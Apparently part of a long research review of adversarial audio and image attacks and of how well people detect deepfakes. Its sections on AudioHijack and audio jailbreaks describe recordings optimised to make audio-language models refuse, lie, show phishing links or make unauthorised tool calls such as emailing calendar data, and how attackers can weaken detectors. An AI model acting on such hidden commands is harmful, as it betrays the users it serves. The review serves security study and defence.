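The distortion hid two of the commands from most listeners but did nothing to hide the third, which the phones recognised less than half as often as before. A sound's effect on a machine therefore does not reliably predict how people will hear it. The workers knew that the recordings contained distorted speech and could replay them, so a device's owner would probably understand even less. But the owner would still hear a strange noise, and the attack stopped working beyond 3.5 metres.

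Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, made the command inaudible by moving it to frequencies above 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing. Phones filter out such frequencies, but only after the sound has passed through the microphone, which distorts it slightly. If s is the incoming sound, the microphone's output is roughly

A·s + B·s²

where A and B are constants. The attacker uses the voice signal m(t) to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency f:

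s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

Squaring this signal produces an ultrasonic part and a part at ordinary frequencies, which equals ½ + m(t) + ½m(t)². The phone's filter removes the ultrasonic part, so the recogniser receives the voice command, m(t), with some distortion, even though nobody in the room heard it.

Zhang's team tested the method on seven speech recognition systems across 16 kinds of device. Their demonstrations included starting a FaceTime call through Siri and changing the navigation system in an Audi. A second attack from the same year, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), worked from more than three metres away on an Android phone and more than two metres on an Amazon Echo.

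The attacker needs an ultrasonic loudspeaker near the device, and the device can check for one. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes a detector called EarArray, which detected inaudible commands with 99.0% accuracy by using the fact that ultrasound fades faster than audible sound. Ultrasonic attacks also depend on the microphone, so they do not threaten an assistant that receives a recording as a file.

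Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used the weights of DeepSpeech, an open speech-to-text model, to compute a perturbation that made it transcribe a recording as any phrase they chose. The altered recording sounded almost the same as the original. They tried ten target phrases on each of 100 recordings, and the transcript matched the target exactly every time. On average, the perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about 3% as high.

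The method also worked on clips of classical music, though the perturbation's peak rose to about 10% of the music's. It could also make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing when someone was speaking. Carlini and Wagner fed the altered recordings directly into the model instead of playing them through a speaker.

These early attacks were hard to use in practice. Hidden commands often required full knowledge of a particular model and worked only with particular microphones and speakers, according to *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019).

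### Why taking in sound directly changes the problem

An attack on a transcription system has to produce the text of a command, and older assistants accepted only commands their developers had defined in advance. An audio-language model can act on a recording without transcribing it, which leaves no text for a filter or a user to check. If the model has tools, the recording can influence which tool it calls and what details it passes to that tool.

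People also use these models differently, asking them to summarise a meeting, identify a piece of music or explain what is happening in a clip. The recording often comes from someone else, and self-hosted agents may fetch audio from web pages or chat messages on their own. Because the user or the agent delivers the sound, the attacker doesn't need to be near the device.

But the attacker now has to override a request they cannot foresee. Carlini and Wagner did not face this problem, because DeepSpeech received only the audio.

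### AudioHijack's threat model

The most systematic test of such an attack is AudioHijack, presented in April 2026 by Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *Repeat-After-Me*. The attacker can change the recording but cannot see or change the user's typed or spoken request. The attacker also has the model's weights, a realistic assumption for open models and commercial services built on them.

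AudioHijack optimises the recording so that the model's reply contains a sentence the attacker has chosen, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack on PandaGPT does. The attacker can also make the model produce a tool call, which the software around the model then carries out.

Making this work on many models, without knowing the user's request and without alerting the user, required Chen's team to overcome three obstacles.

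### Tokens that block the gradient

This obstacle affects only models that convert sound into discrete tokens. Suppose such a model's list of tokens has two entries, 0 and 1, and a feature has the value 0.40. The model converts the feature to 0, the nearer entry. If the attacker raises the feature to 0.45, the model still converts it to 0 and its output stays the same. The gradient is zero, so the attacker can't use it to tell whether the change was in the right direction.

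When calculating the gradient, AudioHijack replaces this hard choice with a weighted blend of all the entries' vectors, where each entry's weight depends on its distance from the feature. In the example, a standard weighting gives the entry 1 a weight of 45% before the change and 47.5% after it, so the gradient now reflects the feature's movement towards the other token.

The attacker still runs the model on real tokens to check the output and uses the blend only to estimate the direction of the next step. The method also adds some randomness when choosing tokens.

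### Requests that compete with the recording

Chen's team found that a recording optimised for one request often failed when the user asked something else. They traced this to attention, the mechanism in a language model that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The reply drew heavily on the recording when an attack succeeded, and more on the user's request when it failed.

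The team's main remedy was to optimise each recording over many different requests, much as attackers do with images. They also added a penalty whenever the recording's share of attention fell below a chosen minimum.

In tests on Voxtral-Mini, an open model from Mistral AI, recordings optimised for a single request succeeded on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the goal, while those optimised for many succeeded on more than 77%. The attention penalty added 11 to 33 percentage points to the single-request attacks but only 1 to 14 points to those optimised for many requests. Training on varied requests therefore contributed more than the penalty did.

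### Noise that sounds like a room

A perturbation strong enough to control the reply under many requests is usually audible as electronic noise. AudioHijack therefore changes the recording's echo instead of adding a separate signal. In a room, a listener hears a sound directly and then again, more faintly, as the walls reflect it. Software can imitate this by making each new sample a weighted sum of current and earlier ones:

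y[n] = Σₖ h[k] · x[n − k]

Here x is the original recording, y is the result, and h[k] is the strength of the echo that arrives k samples late. The attacker starts with values of h measured in a real room and adjusts them separately for each short stretch of the recording. These adjustments produce the attack, but the changes they make to the sound get louder and quieter with the recording.

The complete objective combines the answers to the second and third obstacles:

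minimise average over c of L(M(x̂, c), r) + α · D(x̂, x ∗ h₀) + β · max(κ − W, 0)

In the first term, L is the loss for the attacker's target reply r when the model M receives the altered recording x̂ with a request c. The second term is the distance D between x̂ and the original recording with a natural room echo, x ∗ h₀. The third term is the attention penalty, where W is the attention on the recording and κ is the minimum. The constants α and β weight the last two terms.

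### Results on open models

The team attacked 13 open models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. They tried to make the models do five things that involve no tools: claim to hear nothing, refuse the request, state a falsehood, show a phishing link or take on a strange persona. They tested each altered recording with 100 requests they had not used to make it, for 13,000 trials in total. Three language models judged whether the replies showed the intended behaviour.

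Across the models, the attacks succeeded on average between 84% and 94% of the time, depending on the behaviour. Two models resisted falsehoods slightly better because they tended to correct the false statement later in the same reply.

Success was much lower on SpeechGPT, at 15% to 42%. This model has only about 1,000 audio tokens, while two other models that convert sound into tokens have more than 16,300 each. Chen's team suggests that having fewer tokens gives the attacker fewer inputs to choose from. That is plausible, but SpeechGPT also differs from the others in other ways, and no experiment varied only the number of tokens.

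Three of the models could also use tools. The attacker tried to make them produce either the tool call itself or a sentence announcing the action. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the intended tool, in valid format and with the right details.

| Attacker's goal | Ultravox | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, target written as a tool call | 99% | 92% | 96% | 96% |
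| Web search, target written as a sentence | 100% | 91% | 91% | 94% |
| File download, target written as a tool call | 100% | 83% | 95% | 93% |
| File download, target written as a sentence | 86% | 78% | 89% | 84% |
| Read the calendar, then email it | 95% | 83% | 59% | 79% |

The paper's headline range of 79% to 96% covers all six kinds of misbehaviour, but its lowest and highest figures both come from this table, which covers only three models. The lowest figure is for stealing calendar entries, which took two tool calls. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email, and these attempts counted as failures.

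Most tests used 15-second recordings. To see whether the attack works in recordings as long as a meeting, the team altered 15 seconds of longer clips and tried to make the smallest model, Gemma-3n, say it heard nothing. The success rate fell from 97% in a one-minute clip to 58% in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%. The test did not include tool calls, which shorter recordings affected more than most other goals.

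The models received all the recordings as files, so the results don't show whether the attack would still work through a loudspeaker and microphone in a real, noisy room.

### Three commercial voice agents

Chen's team then sent recordings made using open models to three commercial voice agents. Microsoft Azure's agent is a version of the open Phi-4-Multimodal, and one of Mistral AI's two agents is a version of Voxtral-Mini. Mistral's other agent, Voxtral-Small, has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different and much larger language model.

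| Attacker's goal | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Show a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Take on a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates come from 50 attempts per goal that had already succeeded on the open model, so a new recording would probably do somewhat worse. But a real attacker could also test recordings in advance this way. The researchers gave the agents the same tool definitions as the open models, though they did not know how the services presented those definitions to the model.

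The first two columns show that the attack still works when moved from an open model to its commercial version. Voxtral-Small is a harder test, and the rates were lower for nearly every goal. They were lowest for the phishing link, which has to be correct to the last character. Optimised images have a similar weakness when the attacker needs an unfamiliar model to produce exact text.

Tool misuse still succeeded in 41% of attempts on Voxtral-Small. Schaeffer and colleagues got a weaker result with images, which did not transfer even between models that shared an encoder. However, the two studies differ in too many ways to show that sound transfers better than images, and Voxtral-Small and Voxtral-Mini come from the same developer.

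No one has shown that the attack works on a commercial assistant that has no related open model. Chen's team mentions ChatGPT and Gemini as products that take in outside audio but did not attack either. They acknowledge that the attack still transfers poorly between model families. They reported the problem to Microsoft and Mistral AI before publication.

### Whether people would notice

The paper's title calls the attack imperceptible, but no one tested it on listeners. According to the ethics statement, the experiments involved no human subjects. The appendices contain spectrograms and attention maps but no listening test. The evidence consists of signal measurements and links to sample recordings.

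By these measurements, the echo method does much better than ordinary perturbations. For speech, the difference between the recording altered by the echo method and its reference was 29 decibels quieter than the recording itself, compared with 22 decibels for the better of two methods that add noise. A program that predicts how listeners would rate speech quality gave the echo recordings 3.16 and those with added noise 2.23, out of a maximum of about 4.5. Even the higher score suggests that people could hear some difference.

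For the echo method, the team compared the altered recording with a version of the original that already had a natural echo, so the measurements leave out the echo itself, which may be the most audible change. Someone who knows the original might notice that the speaker now seems to be in a different room.

Most victims would have nothing to compare the recording with, and many genuine recordings have some echo, so they may not notice the attack even when the change is audible. Researchers could test this by playing altered and ordinary recordings to people who have never heard the originals and asking whether anything seems wrong. In 2016, Carlini and colleagues found that listeners understood one supposedly hidden command 94% of the time, which shows why a measurement can't replace such a test.

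### Jailbreaks through sound

Researchers have also used sound for jailbreaks, in which the attacker controls the whole input. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes WhisperInject, which finds a harmful answer in the model's own style and then perturbs a harmless spoken question until the model gives that answer. The attack needs the model's weights. On five open models, its average success ranged from 46% to 81%, depending on the set of requests and the judge. Six listeners always recognised the harmless question, but the researchers did not ask them whether it sounded altered. *Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no weights. The researchers put harmful requests into stories and had a synthetic voice read them in a commanding, warm or urgent tone. Adding these tones to an existing automated search raised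 its success on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, from 89.61% to 98.26%, the highest rate in the paper. The tones made a larger difference on GPT-4o Realtime without that search, where the same stories succeeded 44.4% of the time as text, 48.6% in a neutral voice and 57.9% in the most effective tone. Tone did little without a story or a search. When the voice read out plain harmful requests, an urgent tone raised success on Gemini only from 4.3% to 5.6%.

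### Detecting an altered recording

Chen and colleagues adapted several defences designed for text and for older speech recognisers. Warning Voxtral-Mini about the attack in its prompt, with an example, lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most of the attacker's goals. Asking the model to check whether its reply matched the user's request caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless replies. This check almost never caught refusals or false claims that the model could not hear, since both look like ordinary answers.

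Distorting the recording and comparing the model's outputs before and after detected the attack little better than chance. This method was designed for perturbations that break easily, and the echo seems to survive resampling and filtering. Hiding some of the audio tokens worked better, but when the detector was set so that its rates of false alarms and missed attacks were equal, both were still 21% to 36%.

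The most successful detector relied on the attack's effect on attention. It compared how much the reply drew on the recording and on the user's request throughout the model, and a simple classifier then separated normal patterns from suspicious ones. Of the recordings it flagged, 98% were malicious (precision), and it caught 93% of all malicious recordings (recall). Running it requires access to the model's internal states, which only the provider has in a commercial service.

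The detector's 98% precision would fall where attacks are rare. If half of the test recordings were malicious, it would have flagged about 1.9% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a service where one recording in 1,000 is malicious would get about 20 false alarms for every attack caught.

Chen's team also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and weakens only the term of the attack's objective that draws the model's attention to the recording. The detector's precision fell to 90% and its recall to 69%, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than 10 percentage points. A more determined attacker could optimise directly against the detector's score, but the team did not test this.

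Many of the attempts to steal calendar data failed because Voxtral-Mini requested confirmation before sending an email, which did not require it to detect the altered sound. The model itself controlled whether to request confirmation, whereas in agents such as Claude Duet, software outside the model prompts the user to approve every payment.

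## Adversarial images shown to people

Since 2018, researchers have tested whether perturbations computed to fool machines also shift human judgment. Participants view, for example, an ordinary photograph of a cat that researchers have altered so that image classifiers label it a dog. These experiments don't test whether people can spot a realistic forgery, which misleads by showing a convincing scene that never happened.

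### A glimpse of an altered picture

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether pictures optimised to fool ten image classifiers at once would also mislead people. They used classifiers because they could not calculate gradients through a human brain. They blurred the classifiers' input towards the edges to mimic the eye, which sees fine detail only near the centre of its gaze.

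The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random high-contrast patterns that cut short their processing of the picture. They pressed one of two buttons to say what it showed: a cat or a dog, a spider or a snake, broccoli or cabbage. The perturbation changed pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255, enough for people to notice on the screen. With so little time, people made mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a weak effect of the perturbation could show up as a higher error rate.

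Any added noise can make a picture harder to recognise, so the team used controls. In one, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept the amount and texture of the noise the same but stopped it from lining up with the object, and the inverted perturbation almost never fooled the classifiers. People made more errors when the perturbation was upright. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reused these data and put the average increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. In the cat-and-dog sessions, 22 of 35 participants did worse with the upright perturbation than with the inverted one.

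The other control offered only wrong answers. Participants might see a picture of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Poor image quality alone would not favour either answer, but people chose the targeted one more than half the time in all three groups of pictures. This bias was statistically significant when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

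When Veerabadran's team later repeated the cat-and-dog test with no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the control. The team accepts that perturbations this large may partly hide the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, which could explain some of the original effect.

### Choosing between two altered pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller perturbations, of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a named object. In one example, both pictures showed the same omelette, and the question was which looked more like a cat.

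The team ran three versions of this experiment. The table uses "cat" as the named object throughout and gives the 95% confidence interval for the average share of expected choices across all four budgets.

| The two pictures | Participants | Expected choices | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 53–55% | One picture may simply look sharper |
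| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55–57% | The perturbation may be easier to see in one picture |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 55–57% | The question may seem meaningless |

In the third version, people's answers changed with the question, even though the pictures stayed the same. Always choosing the sharper or more distorted picture could not have produced this pattern.

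With a budget of 2 levels, participants in the third version made the expected choice 52% of the time, while a neural network that the team had not used to make the pictures did so 85.3% of the time. People's bias grew with the budget, but how strongly a picture influenced people correlated only weakly with how strongly it influenced the network, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.29.

### Why a bias is not a deception

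A rate of 52% can be statistically reliable even though the effect is very weak. Someone who answers 100 such questions at random will make the expected choice about 50 times, give or take 5, so a score of 52 is not evidence that the person is biased. In 10,000 random answers, the count would be about 5,000, give or take 50, so 5,200 would be strong evidence of a bias.

The forced choice also removes the information that people normally rely on. Suppose the evidence that a picture shows a cat is m + p, where m comes from the photographed object and p from the perturbation. Comparing two versions of the same photograph gives

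(m + p₁) − (m + p₂) = p₁ − p₂

The omelette cancels out, leaving only the perturbations and the random variation in the viewer's judgment. If that variation follows a bell curve, a rate of 52% means that the perturbations differ by about one twentieth of the variation's standard deviation.

When people compare two altered versions of the same picture, the original object doesn't favour either one, but it does influence their answer when they have to say what a single picture shows. Participants in Veerabadran's study made relatively few errors in a single-picture test, even when pixel values could change by up to 16 levels. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that people typically felt their choices between the paired pictures were arbitrary and still saw the original object clearly, even though the perturbation biased those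 choices.

### Larger shifts from robust networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) got much larger effects by computing perturbations on robust networks, which are trained to resist such perturbations. They compared an ordinary image classifier with three robust versions of it. The 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine animal categories.

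The budget in this study limits the total change to the picture, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, which range from 0 to 1. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart by this measure. The researchers estimate that random changes of up to 30 do not affect which object people recognise.

With a perturbation budget of 30, perturbations designed only to hide the original animal stopped people from naming it about 90% of the time. When the researchers targeted a specific other animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Perturbations from the ordinary network did not steer people toward the targeted animal. Changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds had little effect on how often people stopped naming the original animal.

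The targeted effect began at a much smaller budget. With the most effective network, the share of people who named the chosen animal passed 10% at a budget of about 9. Random guessing would produce a rate close to this, but people who can still recognise a dog would seldom call it a crab.

If the perturbation were spread evenly over the picture, a budget of 9 would change each colour value by about 6 levels out of 255, and a budget of 30 by about 20. A budget of 30 could instead change a tenth of the values by about 62 levels each. These changes are small compared with the difference between two photographs, but at a budget of 30, most people saw a different animal. The study did not test whether they could tell that someone had altered the picture.

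The larger budget doesn't fully explain why these effects were so much stronger than in Veerabadran's study. A limit of 16 levels per colour value allows a total change of up to 24 in a picture of this size, not far below the larger budget of 30. The ordinary network failed at the same budget of 30, which shows that the choice of network mattered more.

### Shared features or faint drawings

Veerabadran and colleagues propose that people and trained networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. They used convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring areas, and self-attention networks, which relate distant parts of an image to each other. Perturbations from both kinds biased people in the expected direction, so the effect probably does not depend on a network's structural resemblance to the brain. When people compared pictures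 from the two kinds, they chose those from self-attention networks about 60% to 63% of the time. The self-attention perturbations followed edges more closely than the convolutional ones.

Shared features would also explain why perturbations made using robust networks are more effective at influencing people. Robust networks are trained to ignore many faint patterns that people also ignore, so a perturbation can change their answers only by altering features that are more likely to matter to people.

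A competing explanation is that the perturbation draws faint but real features of the target, such as the outline of a cat's ear, so someone who calls the picture more cat-like is describing it correctly. Elsayed and colleagues considered this objection. They noticed that their perturbations changed edges and textures, but argued that the picture still showed the original object because people with unlimited time generally recognised it. This argument is harder to apply to Gaziv's pictures, because people still misidentified them when they had longer to look.

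Gaziv and colleagues also blended each picture with a real photograph of the target animal, within the same budget. This had no effect. A robust network's changes may still depict the target, but more efficiently, by altering only the features that matter most for recognition. The two accounts therefore overlap, because any feature that both people and networks use to recognise cats may well be a real feature of cats.

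Researchers disagree about how similarly people and neural networks interpret adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict which label a machine would give an adversarial image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attribute much of this agreement to the limited choice of answers and to educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour. When they controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance. Many of the images in these studies were abstract patterns or had obvious alterations, so the results don't directly show how people respond to Veerabadran's much subtler ones.

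Even robust networks can categorize images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images that made two robust classifiers confidently disagree. For example, one classifier labelled an image a lion and the other labelled it a garbage truck. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of other participants predicted those choices at least 85% of the time.

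The four classifiers' scores had to average about 50%, because whenever one matched a person's choice, the other classifier in its pair did not. One classifier could still have scored much higher than the others, but none did. On images designed to make other pairs of classifiers disagree, each matched people 65% to 72% of the time. This suggests that robust networks share some visual features with people but do not categorize images in the same way.

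### Claims about controlling viewers

Elsayed and colleagues suggested in 2018 that someone might influence an election by altering a politician's photograph to make the politician seem unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. MIT Technology Review covered the study under a headline that made a much stronger claim, *Human brains can be hacked like computers with adversarial examples* (2018). Gaziv and colleagues warned that their findings could help malicious actors subtly disrupt people's perception without consent.

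Veerabadran and colleagues argue that even a weak effect could matter across a population because software can generate altered images automatically. They also say it is still unknown whether a perturbation can target an impression such as trustworthiness, since their experiments tested only categories of objects. The 52% result came from people who had almost nothing else on which to base their choice, because both images showed the same omelette. Voters usually know other things about a politician, and those things differ from one politician to another.

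None of these experiments measured changes in beliefs, trust or later actions, or showed that an effect lasted after the picture disappeared. Later work has extended the findings more than it has repeated them, and there appears to be no published independent replication of the effect at 2 levels. The 2025 paper *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* describes attempts to steer individual participants' choices with images that lie between two categories, such as a bird and a monkey. These images are ambiguous from the start, so influencing how someone labels them is easier than making that person misidentify a clear photograph.

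The most striking evidence for precise control comes from monkeys. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from a brain area involved in recognising objects. Overnight, they fitted a network to the recordings and used it to alter new photographs so that they would activate particular recording sites, typically chosen from about ten. The next day, one site that had fired 54 to 294 times a second for the original photographs averaged 514 for the altered ones. The researchers judged the changes nearly imperceptible by looking at the pictures themselves.

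The monkeys in the same study also saw sequences that resembled video. Each showed eight views of a scene in 1.6 seconds, imitating the way the eyes move around it. The altered sequences produced recognisable versions of the intended patterns of brain activity. But the method required electrodes in each animal's brain and a separate perturbation for every picture. The effects were also smaller than the network predicted, and the experiment did not test whether the monkeys' perception or behaviour changed.

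*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) computed perturbations on models fitted to human brain scans, and reports that the effect of such precisely targeted noise on people's brain responses is still unknown. There appears to be no published test of whether optimised video can control what people believe or do. Research on sound has begun with simpler questions. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, which used sounds that robust and ordinary networks disagree on, as evidence that robust training can bring networks closer to human hearing.

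## How well people, including experts, detect synthetic media

Synthetic media mislead people by looking realistic, unlike the perturbations in the previous section. A doctor who sees a synthetic tumour may interpret the scan correctly and still misdiagnose the patient. Much of the evidence on experts comes from radiologists, whose reports other doctors act on.

### Tumours added to and removed from lung scans

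*CT-GAN* (Mirsky and colleagues, 2019) describes software that can add lung cancer to a CT scan (a three-dimensional X-ray image) or remove it. The software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the middle and uses one of two neural networks to fill the gap to fit the surrounding tissue. The network that adds cancer was trained on large nodules (round growths that may be cancerous) and fills the gap with a similar growth. The network that removes it was trained on tiny, harmless nodules and fills the gap with tissue that looks healthy.

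Three radiologists, with 2, 5 and 7 years of experience, each diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that the study was about tampering. They spent about ten minutes on each scan. The table combines their diagnoses.

| Type of scan | Number of scans | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, no cancer | 10 | 0 of 30 (0%) |
| Genuine, with cancer | 10 | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Cancer added | 30 | 89 of 90 (99%) |
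| Cancer removed | 30 | 81 of 90 (90%) |

The paper reports average success rates of 99.2% for adding cancer and 95.8% for removing it. The 99.2% average also includes results from an automated lung-screening program, which the added cancers fooled every time. The 95.8% average is closer to the share of individual nodules that the radiologists missed (95%) than to the share of patients they misdiagnosed.

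Afterwards, only one of the three radiologists mentioned seeing anything odd, which was some noise where the software had removed a nodule. All three agreed that about a third of the added cancers required immediate surgery or a biopsy.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the tampering in 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell to 70% for added cancers but only to 90% for removed ones. The radiologists identified 2 of the 30 removed nodules and reported 5 removals that had never happened. Removals give a suspicious reader less to inspect than additions do, because they leave only ordinary-looking tissue.

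Detection also depended on the quality of the forgery. When the team simply pasted real tumours into healthy scans, one of the radiologists spotted all ten fakes but called three of ten genuine scans fake.

Three radiologists are a small sample. Mirsky and colleagues argue that adding more radiologists would probably not have changed the results, because the three agreed closely in their diagnoses. That argument is weaker for the test in which the radiologists were warned about fakes, because one of them noticed a pattern that revealed several fakes and the others did not.

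### X-rays from general-purpose image generators

Mirsky's team had to train its own networks on medical scans, but by 2026 researchers could make convincing X-rays by describing them to a commercial image generator. Tordjman and colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Some of the fakes came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and the rest from RoentGen, an open model that makes chest X-rays.

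Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, used newer models from OpenAI and Google and mixed 1,280 synthetic chest X-rays with 320 real ones. A smaller test, in *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, used MRI scans of patients with pituitary tumours.

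| Images | Radiologists | Asked to look for fakes? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o X-rays and real ones | 17 | No | 7 radiologists recognised that some images were synthetic |
| GPT-4o X-rays and real ones | 17 | Yes | 75% of answers correct |
| RoentGen chest X-rays and real ones | 17 | Yes | 70% of answers correct |
| Chest X-rays from newer models and real ones | 4 | Yes | Caught 45.0% of fakes, accepted 92.4% of real images |
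| Synthetic and real MRI scans | 2 | Yes | Caught 17% and 20% of fakes, accepted 80% and 84% of real images |

The press release says that "only 41%" spontaneously identified the GPT-4o images. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) makes clear that this figure refers to 7 of the 17 radiologists, not to the share of fakes they caught. Even those seven were prompted, because the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual.

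Skill in diagnosis did not carry over to detecting fakes. The radiologists in Tordjman's study diagnosed both real and synthetic X-rays with about 92% accuracy, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*. Their accuracy at spotting the GPT-4o images ranged from 58% to 92%, and years of experience made no difference.

Wang's team made half of its fakes from a written description alone and the other half by having the model add a disease to a real, normal X-ray. Radiologists caught 56.1% of the fakes made from text and 34.0% of the edited X-rays. An edited X-ray can keep the anatomy and grain of the original, so fewer details can reveal that it is fake. The same applies to *CT-GAN*, which replaces only a small part of a real scan.

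The radiologists then compared each edited X-ray they had missed with a real X-ray showing the same disease and chose which was synthetic. They were correct 79.1% of the time for images from OpenAI's model and 84.4% for images from Google's, compared with 50% for guessing. The fakes therefore contained visible flaws. But Wang and colleagues point out that a radiologist at work rarely has a matching real image for comparison.

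These forgeries also undermine a common safeguard for medical AI, review by a radiologist. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* distinguishes a model that misinterprets a real image from an image that is synthetic. A radiologist can correct a misinterpretation by looking at the real image, but a synthetic image supports the wrong answer.

### Faces, voices and video

People without special training do little better than chance in most studies. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, reports average accuracy of 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. All four 95% confidence intervals include 50%, so the data do not establish that people beat guessing in any medium. The interval for audio is wide, from 38% to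 83%.

These averages combine crude and convincing fakes from several years, and newer studies suggest that the ranking of media by detection accuracy can change. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), 172 people aged 18 to 30 classified both faces and voices. They got 65.5% of the faces right but only 54.0% of the voices. Someone who did well on faces was hardly more likely to do well on voices.

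Participants' confidence tracked their accuracy somewhat for faces, but for voices, higher confidence went with slightly lower accuracy. A reviewer who asks for a second opinion only when unsure would therefore miss many cloned voices.

The voices in that study came from Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. Their 50 listeners called 58% of cloned voices and 62% of real ones human, a difference that was not statistically significant. Another 50 people heard the same real recordings mixed with generic AI voices, which copy no particular person and sound less natural, and called 81% of the real recordings human. The other voices in a test can therefore change the share of real recordings that people judge to be human by almost 20 percentage points.

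Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from both the real and the synthetic recordings. Listeners might do better with unedited recordings, where a badly imitated breath could reveal a clone.

### A real recording and the right person

Someone who receives a voice message from a relative may want to know whether a person spoke the words and whether that person is the relative. A message from a good impressionist is human speech from the wrong person. A voice clone can also be legitimate, such as when someone who can no longer speak uses a synthetic copy of their old voice.

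Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested separately how well people judge a speaker's identity and whether a voice is real. They cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs' commercial service. In the identity test, 304 participants heard two recordings and said whether the speaker was the same. The researchers did not tell them that some voices might be synthetic. In the realness test, 300 participants heard one recording at a time and said whether it was real.

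| What participants heard | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | Same person? | 100% "same" for the median participant |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | Same person? | 83% "same" for the median participant |
| Two people with similar voices | Same person? | 11% "same" for the median participant |
| A real recording | Real? | 67.4% correct on average |
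| A clone | Real? | 60.8% correct on average |

Participants could usually tell two similar voices apart, so they were not just calling all voices the same. The clones reproduced the cues people use to recognise a speaker. That may be enough for a fraudster who imitates a relative on the phone, because a listener who recognises the voice has little reason to ask whether it is synthetic.

The participants did not know the speakers personally. Barrington and colleagues cite research in which people judged political speeches with at least 80% accuracy, and note that most listeners already know politicians' voices well. Family members might also notice wrong phrasing or an unlikely story, though a frightened parent might listen less carefully than a paid volunteer.

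Similarly, a photograph in an insurance claim may be a genuine, unaltered picture of someone else's car. No test for synthetic images would detect that fraud.

### What a flag means when fakes are rare

Accuracy in a study depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of its items that are fake. Sensitivity is the share of fakes that a reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of real items that the reviewer accepts.

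Suppose an insurance company receives 10,000 photographs, and 1% of them are fake. A reviewer catches 70% of the fakes (sensitivity) and accepts 80% of the real photographs (specificity), wrongly flagging the other 20%.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake photographs | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Real photographs | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,050 | 7,950 | 10,000 |

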